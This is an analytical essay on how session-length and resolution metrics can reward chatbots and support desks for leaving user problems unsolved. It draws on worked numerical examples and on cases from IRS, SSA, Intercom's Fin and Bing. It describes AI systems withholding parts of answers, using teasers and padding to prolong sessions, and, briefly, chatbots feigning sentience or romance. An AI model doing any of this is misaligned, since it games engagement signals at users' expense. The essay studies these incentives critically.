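# Session-length metrics and the incentive for chatbots to leave user problems unresolved

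## The argument, and a worked example

A session is one continuous exchange between a user and a chatbot, from the first message until the user stops. Companies that run chatbots often track how long sessions last, and some use the figure to train a chatbot or choose which version to release. A session-length metric is any measure that rises with the number of messages in a session or the time spent in it. A chatbot can score higher on such a metric by helping more slowly.

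Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. One chatbot explains that the column holds numbers stored as text, tells the user how to convert them, and supplies the corrected formula. The user fixes the sheet and leaves. A second chatbot with the same knowledge replies only that the column may contain text. The user asks how to check, then how to convert the column, then what the formula should look like, and gets one more piece each time. Both users end up with a working spreadsheet, but the second user needed four replies instead of one, so the second chatbot scores four times as high on a metric that counts messages.

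The first three piecemeal replies are partial answers because each leaves out something the user needs and the system could have given. A chatbot that does not know how to convert a column withholds nothing by leaving that step out. A chatbot can also prolong a session with a clarifying question, which asks about the request before or instead of answering it, or with a closing offer, which proposes a next step at the end of a reply ("Would you like a shorter version?"). Both often save the user trouble. A teaser is a closing offer that hints at useful information the chatbot withholds until the user asks. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive manipulative design in language models, has a category for the general pattern, "Interaction Padding", which covers replies that look helpful but prolong the exchange unnecessarily. The category does not show how common such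 replies are.

### What a long session can mean

Session length is easy to confuse with the length of a single reply. A longer reply can shorten the session, because a complete answer is often long and leaves the user with less to ask. Even a specialist review of chatbots built to carry out tasks, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), discusses wordy messages and the number of turns under one heading, though it warns that length alone can mislead and that the right length depends on the conversation's purpose.

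*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines two metrics for a chat app. Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per session, and day-thirty retention is the fraction of users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. A company can compute conversation length within a day. Retention takes at least thirty days, during which the same users must stay on the same version, and Irvine and colleagues call it a challenging and expensive metric for that reason. A developer in a hurry will therefore rely on conversation length.

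Resolution means that the user's problem is solved, whether or not the user says so. Customer-service departments have long tried to measure it, for instance by first contact resolution, the share of problems solved the first time a customer gets in touch. Some chatbot software also records outcomes separately from length. Microsoft's *Measuring chatbot outcomes*, a guide to its Copilot Studio tool, sorts the sessions in which a user engages into resolved, escalated and abandoned. A session can count as resolved if, for example, the user confirms that it succeeded. But the spreadsheet user who got everything in one reply didn't confirm that it had worked, and in a log of messages that session looks much like one where the user read a single useless reply and gave up.

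Long sessions are also ambiguous, because the user may be absorbed or stuck. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) describes the same problem with page views at Google. A rise can mean that people like a feature, or that they are lost in a confusing interface and clicking around to find a way out. The paper therefore treats engagement, retention and task success as separate categories of measurement. Mariya Yao, citing İlker Köksal of the analytics firm Botanalytics, wrote in VentureBeat that a chatbot has failed if ordering an Uber takes more than fifty exchanges, because the app would have been quicker. Chatbots built for entertainment normally have longer conversations.

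Absorbed users are not always well served, either. In the chat logs analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience predicted a remainder more than 50% longer. The analysis controls for where the message falls in the conversation, but these are still correlations, and people inclined to talk for hours may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

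Extra turns can also help. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) is a small case study of a workplace chatbot running on GPT-4, in which paid online raters scored its handling of questions suited to discussion. Helpfulness rose with the number of turns, then dropped noticeably at seven. The study found no single best length, because a good follow-up question could shorten the exchange and a poor one could lengthen it.

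The closest formal treatment comes from research on social media. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. When the current one doesn't, a reflective self decides whether to stay. If users had only the reflective self, they would continue until satisfied, and longer sessions would mean happier users. With the impulsive self, a user can spend a long session on the platform while getting very little from it by the reflective self's standard. The model describes the absorbed user. The user with the broken spreadsheet feels no such pull and stays only because the job is unfinished. The worked example below uses this simpler case.

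Researchers who build task-oriented chatbots have mostly avoided the problem by penalizing length. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) scores a successful dialogue at 20 points minus the number of turns. Under that rule, the complete spreadsheet answer earns 19 points and the piecemeal one earns 16. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives a similar scheme, which adds 30 points for success and subtracts 10 for failure and 1 for every turn. Developers choose whether an extra message raises or lowers the score.

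### How a message count reaches the replies

A metric can affect what a chatbot writes only if it influences training or the choice between replies. The usual instrument is a reward model, which is trained to predict a score for a reply. The developer then uses it to train the chatbot or to choose among its replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives. These models turn something hard to specify into a single number that training can increase. The most common kind learns from pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one.

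Human judgments are expensive to collect, while data on user behaviour is free. A developer can therefore replace the judgment with a continuation label, which marks a reply as good if the user sent another message after it, as Irvine and colleagues did for the Chai app. In both spreadsheet sessions, this label penalises the reply that resolves the problem. It marks the complete answer as bad because the user left after it. In the piecemeal session, it marks the first three replies as good and the fourth, which finishes the job, as bad.

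Best-of-N selection uses such a reward model to score N candidate replies from the chatbot and sends the one with the highest score. As Lambert points out, this leaves the underlying model unchanged. The chatbot therefore does not have to learn to withhold anything. If a few candidates happen to be less complete than the rest, and the reward model has learned that less complete replies draw further messages, the user will see those replies more often.

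A developer can also use session length to compare whole versions of a product in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the test good evidence that one version causes longer sessions than the other. The developer has to measure something else to learn whether sessions grew because users enjoyed themselves or because they were stuck.

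An A/B test only has to compare versions of a chatbot, but training has to judge individual replies, which raises the problem of credit assignment. Suppose a session runs to twelve messages and the system receives a reward for all twelve. The length may be due to a partial answer in the second reply, a joke in the fifth, a hard problem or a talkative user, and the reward doesn't show which. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training for task success. One reward at the end of a session gives equal credit to good questions, errors and later repairs of those errors, so it shows whether the session succeeded but not which replies made the difference. *MICA* (2026), on emotional-support dialogue, also criticizes reducing a whole conversation to one reward. A reward for total session length should therefore be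 an imprecise incentive to withhold help. Over enough sessions, partial answers would still receive more reward on average, but with a lot of noise.

A continuation label is more precise because it credits one reply with what the user did next. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that per-reply signals can change a system's behaviour, though their signal has the opposite sign. Preceding replies earn +1 when the user confirms or closes the conversation, and −1 when the user asks for clarification or challenges a solution. They added this signal to an end-of-session reward for task success and trained two small language models against a simulated user. Compared with the end-of-session reward alone, average success across nine sets of service tasks rose by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger. In a single-run check, scrambling which reactions counted as good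 erased the gain. Simulated users are more orderly than real ones, but the user's next message still seems to carry information that training can use. A developer who counts every further message as success uses that information with the sign reversed whenever the user came to get something done.

### Five premises

The argument that session-length metrics lead chatbots to leave problems unresolved can now be put as five premises.

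1. The developer trains or selects the system on session length.
2. Resolution ends the session.
3. The system can produce replies that lengthen a session by withholding help.
4. The training labels credit those replies.
5. Nothing else outweighs the gain, such as lost users, poor ratings or the cost of each message.

If all five hold, training or selection will favour replies that leave the problem unsolved for longer, and some users will give up before they get a solution.

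A chatbot can come to leave problems unresolved without anyone intending it. It doesn't need a goal of keeping people around, because selecting for longer sessions favors whichever of its existing replies happen to prolong them. The developer may sincerely believe that long sessions mean users are happy. Kleinberg and colleagues make the strongest version of this point. In their model, a platform that aims only at its users' welfare still harms them, because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want.

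However, each premise can fail for a different reason. Companies differ in whether they train or select on session length. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta selected training data for its social chatbots partly with a model that predicts whether the user will continue within ten minutes. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent and adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It says it also tracks retention, meaning whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is OpenAI's own account of its aims, and it gives no detail about training labels.

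The premise that solving a user's problem ends the session clearly holds when someone wants a formula fixed. It may not hold when one solved problem leads to the next, and it hardly applies to someone who opened the app for company. Almost any chatbot that can give a complete answer can also withhold part of it, but it has other ways to keep a user talking, such as being funnier or warmer, or suggesting a next step the user had not thought of. If training reinforces these other ways first, sessions may lengthen without making anyone worse off.

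The labels matter because a developer can care about session length and still fail to reward withholding help, for instance by spreading the reward so thinly over a long conversation that no single habit stands out. A developer that only runs A/B tests has no labels, but choosing the winning version serves the same purpose. The argument depends most on the last premise, since almost every company has some reason to want users to succeed, and how much it depends on that premise can partly be calculated.

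### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two chatbots know the same things. Each reply resolves the user's problem with probability p. After a reply that fails, the user gives up with probability q = 0.1 and otherwise sends another message. The complete answerer includes everything it knows about the problem in each reply and has p = 0.8, while the partial answerer leaves some of it out and has p = 0.4.

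A reply ends the session in one of two ways. Either it resolves the problem, with probability p, or it fails and the user gives up, with probability (1 − p)q. The chance that any given reply is the last is therefore p + (1 − p)q, and the expected number of replies is 1 divided by that chance:

expected replies = 1/(p + (1 − p)q)

share resolved = p/(p + (1 − p)q)

The complete answerer's chance of ending the session after each reply is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives an average of 1.22 replies per session and resolves 98% of sessions. The partial answerer's chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, which gives an average of 2.17 replies and resolves 87%. The partial answerer's sessions are therefore 78% longer, and its users leave with the problem unsolved more than five times as often. A developer who looked only at average session length would release the partial answerer.

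Suppose users return for another session with probability 0.9 after a resolution and 0.3 after giving up. The complete answerer's users then return after about 88.5% of sessions, and the partial answerer's after about 82.2%. The expected number of sessions per user, including the first, is 1 divided by the chance of not returning, which gives 8.7 for the complete answerer and 5.6 for the partial one. Multiplying by the average session length gives 10.6 replies per user for the complete answerer and 12.2 for the partial one, so the partial answerer has more total messages even though its users return less often.

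The example so far assumes that users don't mind a slow resolution, provided they get one in the end. If the partial answerer's slowness makes users less likely to return after a resolution, with the probability falling from 0.9 to 0.8, they stay for only 3.8 sessions and 8.2 replies, and the partial answerer scores lower on both measures.

| Chatbot | Replies per session | Share resolved | Chance of return after resolution | Sessions per user | Replies per user |
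|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answerer | 1.22 | 98% | 0.9 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Partial answerer, users forgive delay | 2.17 | 87% | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.2 |
| Partial answerer, users punish delay | 2.17 | 87% | 0.8 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

The argument therefore depends on how much delay discourages users from returning, and in this example a small drop is enough to undermine it. The break-even point is a return probability of 0.87 for users the partial answerer eventually satisfies. If slow help reduces the number of these users who return by more than three in every hundred, withholding no longer increases even the raw message count.

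Withholding increases the message count as long as a failed reply is less likely than a successful one to be the user's last contact with the product. A reply that resolves the problem ends the visit, and one time in ten the user never starts another. A failed reply makes the user give up one time in ten, and seven in ten of those users never return, so it loses the user for good only 7% of the time. The result also depends on how patient users are within a session. If they gave up after more than one failed reply in seven, instead of one in ten, the complete answerer would collect more messages in total even with no penalty for slow resolutions.

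The partial answerer does worse on other measures from the start. In the version where users forgive delay, it resolves about 4.9 problems per user over the whole relationship, while the complete answerer resolves 8.5. It also needs 2.5 replies to solve each problem, compared with 1.25. A company that charges a flat subscription and pays for the computing behind every reply would spend twice as much per solved problem and keep its customers for fewer visits. A company that sells advertising by the minute might be content with the same figures.

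Real users differ in patience, and a piecemeal chatbot usually gets closer to the answer with each reply, whereas the example gives every reply the same chance of success. The example also leaves out timing, which is probably the more serious omission. The gain in session length appears in the first session, but the loss builds up over later ones, so a test that stops early records the 78% gain and little of the loss. The loss may also build up unevenly. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, changes to a platform can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit "cold turkey", and a company watching session length would see only improvement until then.

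## Customer service, where solving the problem ends the contact

A company that answers its own customers' questions usually pays for every contact and earns nothing from it. Each extra minute on the phone adds to wages, and a customer who has to call twice costs about twice as much. De Véricourt and Zhou (2005) write in *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure* that managers have traditionally run customer-service call centers as cost centers, spending as little as they can while keeping waits under a target. The argument's fifth premise, that nothing outweighs the gain from a longer session, fails here because a longer session brings the company no gain.

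Support desks still leave many problems unsolved. Managers can't easily tell whether a problem was solved, so they rely on figures that are easier to collect. The company that pays for each contact also often hires another firm to handle it, and that firm may profit from every call.

### What a support desk counts

Average handle time, the average time an agent spends on one contact, is a session-length metric, but managers try to reduce it. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, the IRS, found that the agency's chat software miscalculated handle time. IRS technicians suspected that agents were leaving finished chats open until the system closed them after four hours. Some reports showed one agent working 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three.

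Service desks often measure first contact resolution, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, by tracking repeat contacts. They count a contact as resolved if the customer does not return with the same problem within a set window, which can be anywhere from a day to a month. In academic work, *Threshold Routing to Trade Off Waiting and Call Resolution in Call Centers* likewise defines call resolution as the percentage of calls that do not result in callbacks. Suppose a customer calls about a broken router on the first of the month, and the desk uses a seven-day window. The call counts as a failure if she calls again on the fourth, but as a success if she waits until the tenth. If she gives up and buys a new router, it counts as a success however long the window is.

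Containment, which many customer service departments call deflection, is the share of contacts that never reach a human, either because a bot or recorded menu handled them or because the customer left. The measure is popular because human agents are the expensive part of the operation, but it doesn't show whether the customer's problem was solved. The IRS uses "deflected" slightly differently. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, IRS agents close a chat with the code "Resolved or deflected" both when they have satisfied the taxpayer's inquiry and when they have sent the taxpayer to another part of the agency.

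### Paying per call and paying per solved problem

When a company outsources its support desk, the contract determines whether a contact costs the vendor money or earns it money. Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky's *Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry* (2008) analyzes types of contract that one large vendor used, including payment for time and payment per call. A vendor paid per call earns more when customers call often, while one paid for time earns more when calls run long. Payment for time is the closest parallel in customer service to training a chatbot on session length. The contracts could also include service-level agreements and limits on how fast agents work, so clients did not have to rely on the payment rule alone.

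An example with invented prices shows what payment per call rewards. Two vendors each take on 1,000 customer problems. One solves a problem on 70% of calls and the other on 90%, and customers keep calling until their problem is solved. The average number of calls per problem is 1 divided by the resolution rate, or 1.43 for the first vendor and 1.11 for the second. (This is the formula from the earlier worked example, with the chance of giving up set to zero.) Each call costs either vendor $3 to answer. The client pays either $5 per call or $6 per solved problem.

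| Vendor | Calls per 1,000 problems | Income at $5 per call | Profit at $5 per call | Income at $6 per solved problem | Profit at $6 per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 70% of calls | 1,429 | $7,143 | $2,857 | $6,000 | $1,714 |
| Solves 90% of calls | 1,111 | $5,556 | $2,222 | $6,000 | $2,667 |

When the client pays per call, the worse vendor earns 29% more from the same customers. It could cut its price to $4 a call, win the contract as the lower bidder, and still bill the client a total of $5,714, which is more than the better vendor would have charged. Paying per solved problem makes the better vendor more profitable, because each vendor then has to cover the cost of repeat calls itself. The better vendor keeps this advantage as long as its cost per call is less than 29% above its rival's, a limit that matters because careful calls probably take longer.

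Some callers will give up instead of ringing back. If half do so after each failed call, the figures fall to 1.18 and 1.05 calls per problem, and the worse vendor's extra income shrinks from 29% to 12%. Its customers are worse off, though, because 18% of their problems now never get solved, against 5% for the other vendor. A repeat-contact window would overstate the worse vendor's resolution rate as 85% instead of 70%, because half of the people it failed would not call again and their problems would be counted as solved.

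Paying for resolutions does not fully fix the incentive either. *Call Center Outsourcing* (Ren and Zhou, 2008) models a vendor that decides how many agents to employ and how much effort to put into quality, measured by the percentage of calls resolved. It compares a "piecemeal" contract, which pays per call, with one that pays per call resolved. Either contract can lead the vendor to hire the number of agents that is best for the vendor and its client together, but under both, service quality stays below the level that would be best for them.

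Payment per call would have this effect because the fee doesn't depend on quality. Payment per resolution probably falls short because the vendor bears the whole cost of extra effort and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a solved problem is worth $10 to the client, which pays the vendor $6 for it. The vendor will not spend $8 of staff time to solve one more problem, although the two firms together would be $2 better off. The client could raise the fee to $10, but would then gain nothing from the resolution. Ren and Zhou propose two other contracts that get both staffing and quality right. The choice between them depends on whether the client can observe the vendor's effort and write it into the contract.

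### Hurrying callers off the line

De Véricourt and Zhou model how failed calls affect the call center itself, leaving out contracts. They began with a large European telecommunications company whose customers had to speak to more than three agents, on average, to get one problem solved, though most of the problems were simple. If every agent had the same chance of success, fewer than one call in three would have solved the customer's problem. De Véricourt and Zhou blame high staff turnover, which left agents undertrained, and pay schemes that rewarded agents for the number of calls they took or for short handle times. They write that agents on such schemes sometimes rush to end a call without making sure they have fixed the underlying problem.

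Their model gives each agent a speed μ, the number of calls handled per hour, and a probability p that a call resolves the customer's problem. Customers whose problems remain unsolved rejoin the queue at once. An agent therefore solves pμ problems per hour. An agent who handles 12 calls an hour and solves half of them has an average handle time of 5 minutes, while a colleague who handles 8 and solves 90% averages 7.5 minutes. A manager who judges them by handle time will prefer the first agent. But the first agent solves 6 problems an hour and sends 6 callers back into the queue, while the second solves 7.2 and sends back fewer than one.

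De Véricourt and Zhou prove that, to minimize the total time customers spend getting a problem solved, a call center should send a call to the type of agent with the highest pμ whenever one is free. They suggest judging and paying agents by pμ too. Their result assumes that dissatisfied customers call back instead of taking their business elsewhere. That is reasonable for a phone company's support line, and the repeat calls make a failed call expensive for whoever runs the line. Their claim that pay schemes caused agents to rush comes from their own experience and an industry source, and they did not test it by changing how agents were paid.

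A session-length metric can do harm whether it rewards long calls or short ones. A vendor paid by the minute has a reason to drag a call out, and an agent with a handle-time target has a reason to cut it short. In both cases, the customer may hang up with the problem unsolved.

### Keeping callers away from a human

A containment target has a different weakness, because a bot can meet it by making it hard to reach a person. KFF Health News describes a call that John McGing, a former employee of the US Social Security Administration, made to the agency on his son's behalf. He wanted to know how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claim back. An AI bot repeated stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only after the bot "glitched or whatever". Under a containment metric, the call would have counted as a success if McGing had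 hung up in frustration, but would have counted against the bot because he reached someone who might help.

One caller's bad experience is little evidence of how often this happens, and the agency's own figures are impressive. Fox News, citing an audit by the agency's inspector general, reported that automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before. The Social Security Administration (2025) said the audit had confirmed that its published metrics were accurate. It reported that the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September, while it served 65% more callers than in the previous year. Some of the automated calls must have helped people, since the systems let callers complete common tasks without waiting for an agent.

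The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *SSA's Telephone Metrics* examined whether the telephone metrics were accurate and how performance had changed. An accurate wait time does not show whether the caller got an answer. According to Fox News, callers who accept a callback are counted as having waited zero minutes, however long the agency takes to call them. A few months before the audit appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that it was unclear if the agency's phone data took into account whether callers' problems were resolved.

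The IRS has the same gap in its chat service, which it introduced to steer taxpayers toward online tools and away from the phone. Taxpayers start with an automated chatbot and can ask for a human at the end. IRS officials credited the chatbots with reducing demand on the phone lines, but TIGTA found that the agency had never done the analysis to support this. TIGTA counted 635,684 live chats in the reports for 2023 and 2024, of which the IRS had classified 46% as resolved. The other 54% included 136,838 people who left before an agent joined the chat. The IRS normally excludes these people, which raises the resolved share to 58%. Neither percentage is reliable, because agents sometimes chose several closing codes for one chat or none at all, and the only code that counts as resolved also covers people whom the agent referred elsewhere.

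The IRS has not offered taxpayers a survey after live chats since September 2022, MeriTalk reported. It does survey people who use its automated bots, and one question is whether the bot helped. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, asked in its *MSP #3* recommendations for a metric of whether the bots had resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS pointed to the bot survey, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that measuring satisfaction alone would not show why interactions fail. It also complained that the phone surveys miss people whose calls drop before the end.

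The IRS also plans to report the percentage of inquiries it resolves across phone calls, chats and paper. It would add the calls and chats it answers to the paper cases it closes and divide the sum by everything it receives, so a caller who got the wrong answer would count as resolved. The Accounts Management division proposed this measure. TIGTA estimated that 34% of the almost 2.4 million taxpayers who called that division did not receive quality service, the Journal of Accountancy reported. That estimate covers rude agents and long holds as well as dropped calls and wrong information, so it doesn't measure how many problems went unsolved.

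### Fin, and the customer who leaves in silence

Some companies that sell AI support agents now charge per resolution, the kind of contract Ren and Zhou analyzed. A well-known example is Fin, from the customer-service software company Intercom. Intercom's *Where chatbots stop, Fin keeps going* claims that Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations, at $0.99 each. The meaning of that claim depends on how Intercom defines a resolution.

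In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's current guide to billing, Sher gives two ways for a conversation to count as resolved. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for instance by writing "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The guide confirms that Intercom charges even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, unless Fin notices the frustration and passes the customer to a human. For companies that use Fin with another vendor's help-desk software, 24 hours of silence from the customer is enough for an assumed resolution. Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* sets a higher standard, describing an AI agent that "confirms resolution with the customer".

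The rules do give the buyer some protection. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It does not charge for a reply to a greeting, and it normally does not charge when the customer asks for a human. But if the buyer has set Fin to collect details before the handover, and the customer asks for a human and then stops responding without supplying them, Intercom still bills for a resolution.

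Intercom also charges at most once per conversation, however many messages it contains. A version of Fin that gave out help one piece at a time would earn Intercom nothing extra, cost it more in computing, and give the customer more chances to ask for a human. This pricing removes the reward for partial answers that draw further questions, but it rewards answers that end the conversation, whether or not they are right. Intercom earns $0.99 when a customer reads a plausible but wrong answer and leaves, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question first and gets no reply, because Intercom treats that conversation as abandoned. The prices alone do not show that Intercom has trained Fin to favor answers that end conversations, and a company that found it was paying for bad answers could cancel.

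An assumed resolution is almost the exact reverse of a continuation label, which rewards a reply when the user sends another message. Both depend on whether the user writes again, which does not show whether someone who stopped had fixed the problem or given up on it.

In March 2026 Intercom announced that it would charge for "outcomes" rather than only for resolutions. An outcome can also be a handover to a human, if the buyer set up Fin to make one at that point in a procedure. The fee is the same $0.99, so in these cases Intercom has no reason to keep the customer with the bot. But Intercom still earns nothing from a handover the buyer did not plan, such as when a customer loses patience and asks for a person. If that customer leaves without saying anything, Intercom earns the full fee.

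### How often "resolved" customers come back

The obvious check is to count how many customers return after the software marks a conversation as resolved. Independent figures from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and the most specific ones come from posts on Intercom's customer forum.

In May 2025 a customer, bosbeest (2025), reported in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* on a review of four weeks of support tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. That leaves 7 real resolutions out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). If Intercom billed all 16, each solved problem cost $2.26 instead of $0.99. The sample is tiny and comes from someone who was already complaining about the product, so it shows little more than that the count can be badly wrong for one company.

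In the same thread, Intercom withdrew a statement it had made at a public event that month, that it would not charge if a human colleague replied to the customer after Fin. It said that only a request for help from the customer cancels the charge. The charge therefore stands even if an employee sees that Fin's answer is wrong and corrects it before the customer complains. Bosbeest suspected that Intercom was afraid of abuse. Under the withdrawn rule, a buyer could avoid every fee by having an employee send a short message after each of Fin's answers, so the buyer has as much reason to undercount resolutions as Intercom has to overcount them.

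Another support team using Fin had a much better experience. In August 2026, evidueMaker (2026) asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether anyone had matched Fin's resolved conversations against later emails and phone calls, and whether the share of customers who came back was nearer 2% or 20%. The poster said they hoped to build a product for auditing such figures. Nobody who replied had measured the rate. One participant had audited a desk with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful that Fin had counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. Some of these customers had abandoned the conversation, come back through another channel and immediately demanded a human. The participant thought that Fin's first answer had nearly always been good and that the customers had ignored or disliked it. This is a support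 team's judgment of its own customers, and an audit that starts from Fin's conversations can easily miss people who returned by phone.

The two accounts are too far apart to support a general estimate. Both may be accurate, since companies differ in how well they have set up Fin and in how hard their customers' questions are. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, makes the second point, noting that resolving 85% of password resets is a different achievement from resolving 65% of all customer questions.

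Better figures are now possible. In May 2026, Osmundsen asked Intercom to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen period after Fin resolves the last one (*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, 2026). Intercom marked the request as released the following month. This repeat-contact window for chatbots counts people even if they don't reopen the old thread, but it misses those who phone or write to an address outside Intercom's system. A reply to evidueMaker describes how a company could track repeat contact itself by matching customers across all its channels, flagging anyone who got in touch within 72 hours and then within seven days, and reading a sample to separate old problems from new ones.

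The customer's behavior may still mislead the company. Another person replied that Fin can now issue refunds and change subscriptions. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way will leave satisfied even if the payment never went through, and the company can find that out only by checking its billing records.

### What carries over to general assistants

A company that runs its own support desk pays for unsolved problems because customers call again. The provider of a general assistant such as ChatGPT also pays for the computing behind each message, but most of the burden of a poor answer falls on the user, who has to spend time asking again. Under a flat subscription, the extra messages only add to the provider's expenses. A provider that charges by use or sells advertising alongside the conversation is closer to the vendor paid per call, which profits from a 70% resolution rate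 as long as customers with unsolved problems keep calling.

People are less likely to keep coming back to a general assistant, though. Someone with a question about a tax bill has to return to the tax agency, but someone with a broken spreadsheet formula can try another chatbot or a search engine. This should discourage providers from withholding help, if users can tell they are getting less than they could. It also makes failures harder to count, because a dissatisfied user may not return.

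Support desks and general assistants differ most in what the provider can observe. A support desk deals with a limited range of problems and often holds records that show whether it solved them, such as a refund that reached the customer's account. A general assistant may be asked about anything, and its provider usually sees only the conversation. A user's silence is as ambiguous there as it is with Fin. Web search has the same difficulty, since a person who leaves a results page without clicking may have found the answer there. The assistant's provider could use the repeat-contact window and check whether the same user asks about the same formula again within a week. This would miss users who took the question to a competitor, just as Intercom misses customers who phone instead.

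## Web search, where worse results produced more queries

People use a search engine to get an answer, and if the first results don't help, they can immediately try another query. Search companies count those queries and run A/B tests on millions of users, so they can measure unusually well how people respond when a question-answering product gets worse. On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, people entered more queries when the results got worse.

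Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe puzzling results from A/B tests at Microsoft. In one test, a bug gave users very poor search results, and distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives had set two main long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to pursue them. A team that chose between versions only by queries and revenue would have released the bug.

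The bug made the ordinary search results worse but didn't affect the ads. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money for a while, until customers go elsewhere. They expected Bing to lose users in the same way, but the test of the bug did not measure that loss.

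### Splitting the query count

To explain how a bad product could score so well, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A search session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Only distinct queries count, so repeating a query within half an hour doesn't increase the total.

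The first term is no use in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users see each version. Kohavi and colleagues wanted the second term, sessions per user, to rise, since satisfied people come back more often. They wanted the third, queries per session, to fall, because someone who finds the answer with one query has been served better than someone who needs three. They would have preferred to count queries per task, but a search engine can't easily tell where one task ends. Queries per session can also fall because users give up, so Kohavi and colleagues considered a drop good only if users completed their tasks.

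The terms can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a search engine has 1,000 users who each start ten sessions a month and make two queries per session. Its results then get worse, so users need 10% more queries per session.

| Month | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Worse results, users keep coming | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
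| Worse results, users cut back | 1,000 | 9 | 2.2 | 19,800 |

The company comes out behind once sessions per user fall by more than about 9%.

The same formula works for a chatbot, with messages in place of queries. A developer who rewards long sessions is trying to increase messages per session, the one term that Kohavi and colleagues wanted to reduce. Retention affects the other two terms.

### Making search worse on purpose

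*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that made search results worse deliberately, whereas the Bing bug did so by accident. The experiment randomly split 2.2 million users of a widely used search engine in the United States into two groups of about equal size and tracked their behavior for 47 days between January and March 2011. One group kept the current ranking algorithm, and the other got an older, less sophisticated one that scored about three points lower on NDCG, a standard measure of how well a ranking puts the most relevant results first.

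In the second group, nearly every query returned a different top ten. Many of the changes were so far down the page that users would hardly notice, but some were obvious. A search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's general homepage, then a how-to article and a Wikipedia page, whereas the current algorithm put the page people wanted first.

On the first day, users with the worse ranking made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group. The gap of more than 2% narrowed to about 1% and stayed there for the first two weeks. Sessions per user, the figure that Kohavi and colleagues wanted to increase, also rose for the first three days before it began to fall. The cumulative difference in sessions became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, and by then it was a loss. A company that stopped the test after three days would have seen more queries per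 session and more sessions per user. The share of queries after which the user clicked a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds fell immediately, which was a warning that the results were worse.

Averaged over all users, the later drop in search days was only about 0.3%. Users with the worse ranking searched on 4.500 days during the experiment, compared with 4.515 for the others. Song and colleagues found no sign that more of them had left the search engine.

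That average includes many people who never saw a really bad page. Song and colleagues therefore had human assessors rate the results, and picked out roughly 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse. They followed 5,134 people in the degraded group who first made one of these queries after the third week, and 5,287 people in the other group who had made the same queries. The two sets of users had behaved alike until then. After the bad results, sessions per user dropped by 5% within a few days, and by 20% at worst. The number of different queries each person made rose for about a week as they rephrased their questions, and later fell below that of the other group.

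These users also began making easier searches. Navigational queries, such as "facebook", which people use to reach a site they already know, rose from around 40% of their searches to as much as 64%. Song and colleagues conclude that people had stopped trusting the search engine with harder questions. They suggest that some of those questions went to a competitor, though the experiment did not track this. As users turned to easier queries, the share of queries that led to a click recovered to about the level of the other group, so the problem was no longer visible in that figure alone.

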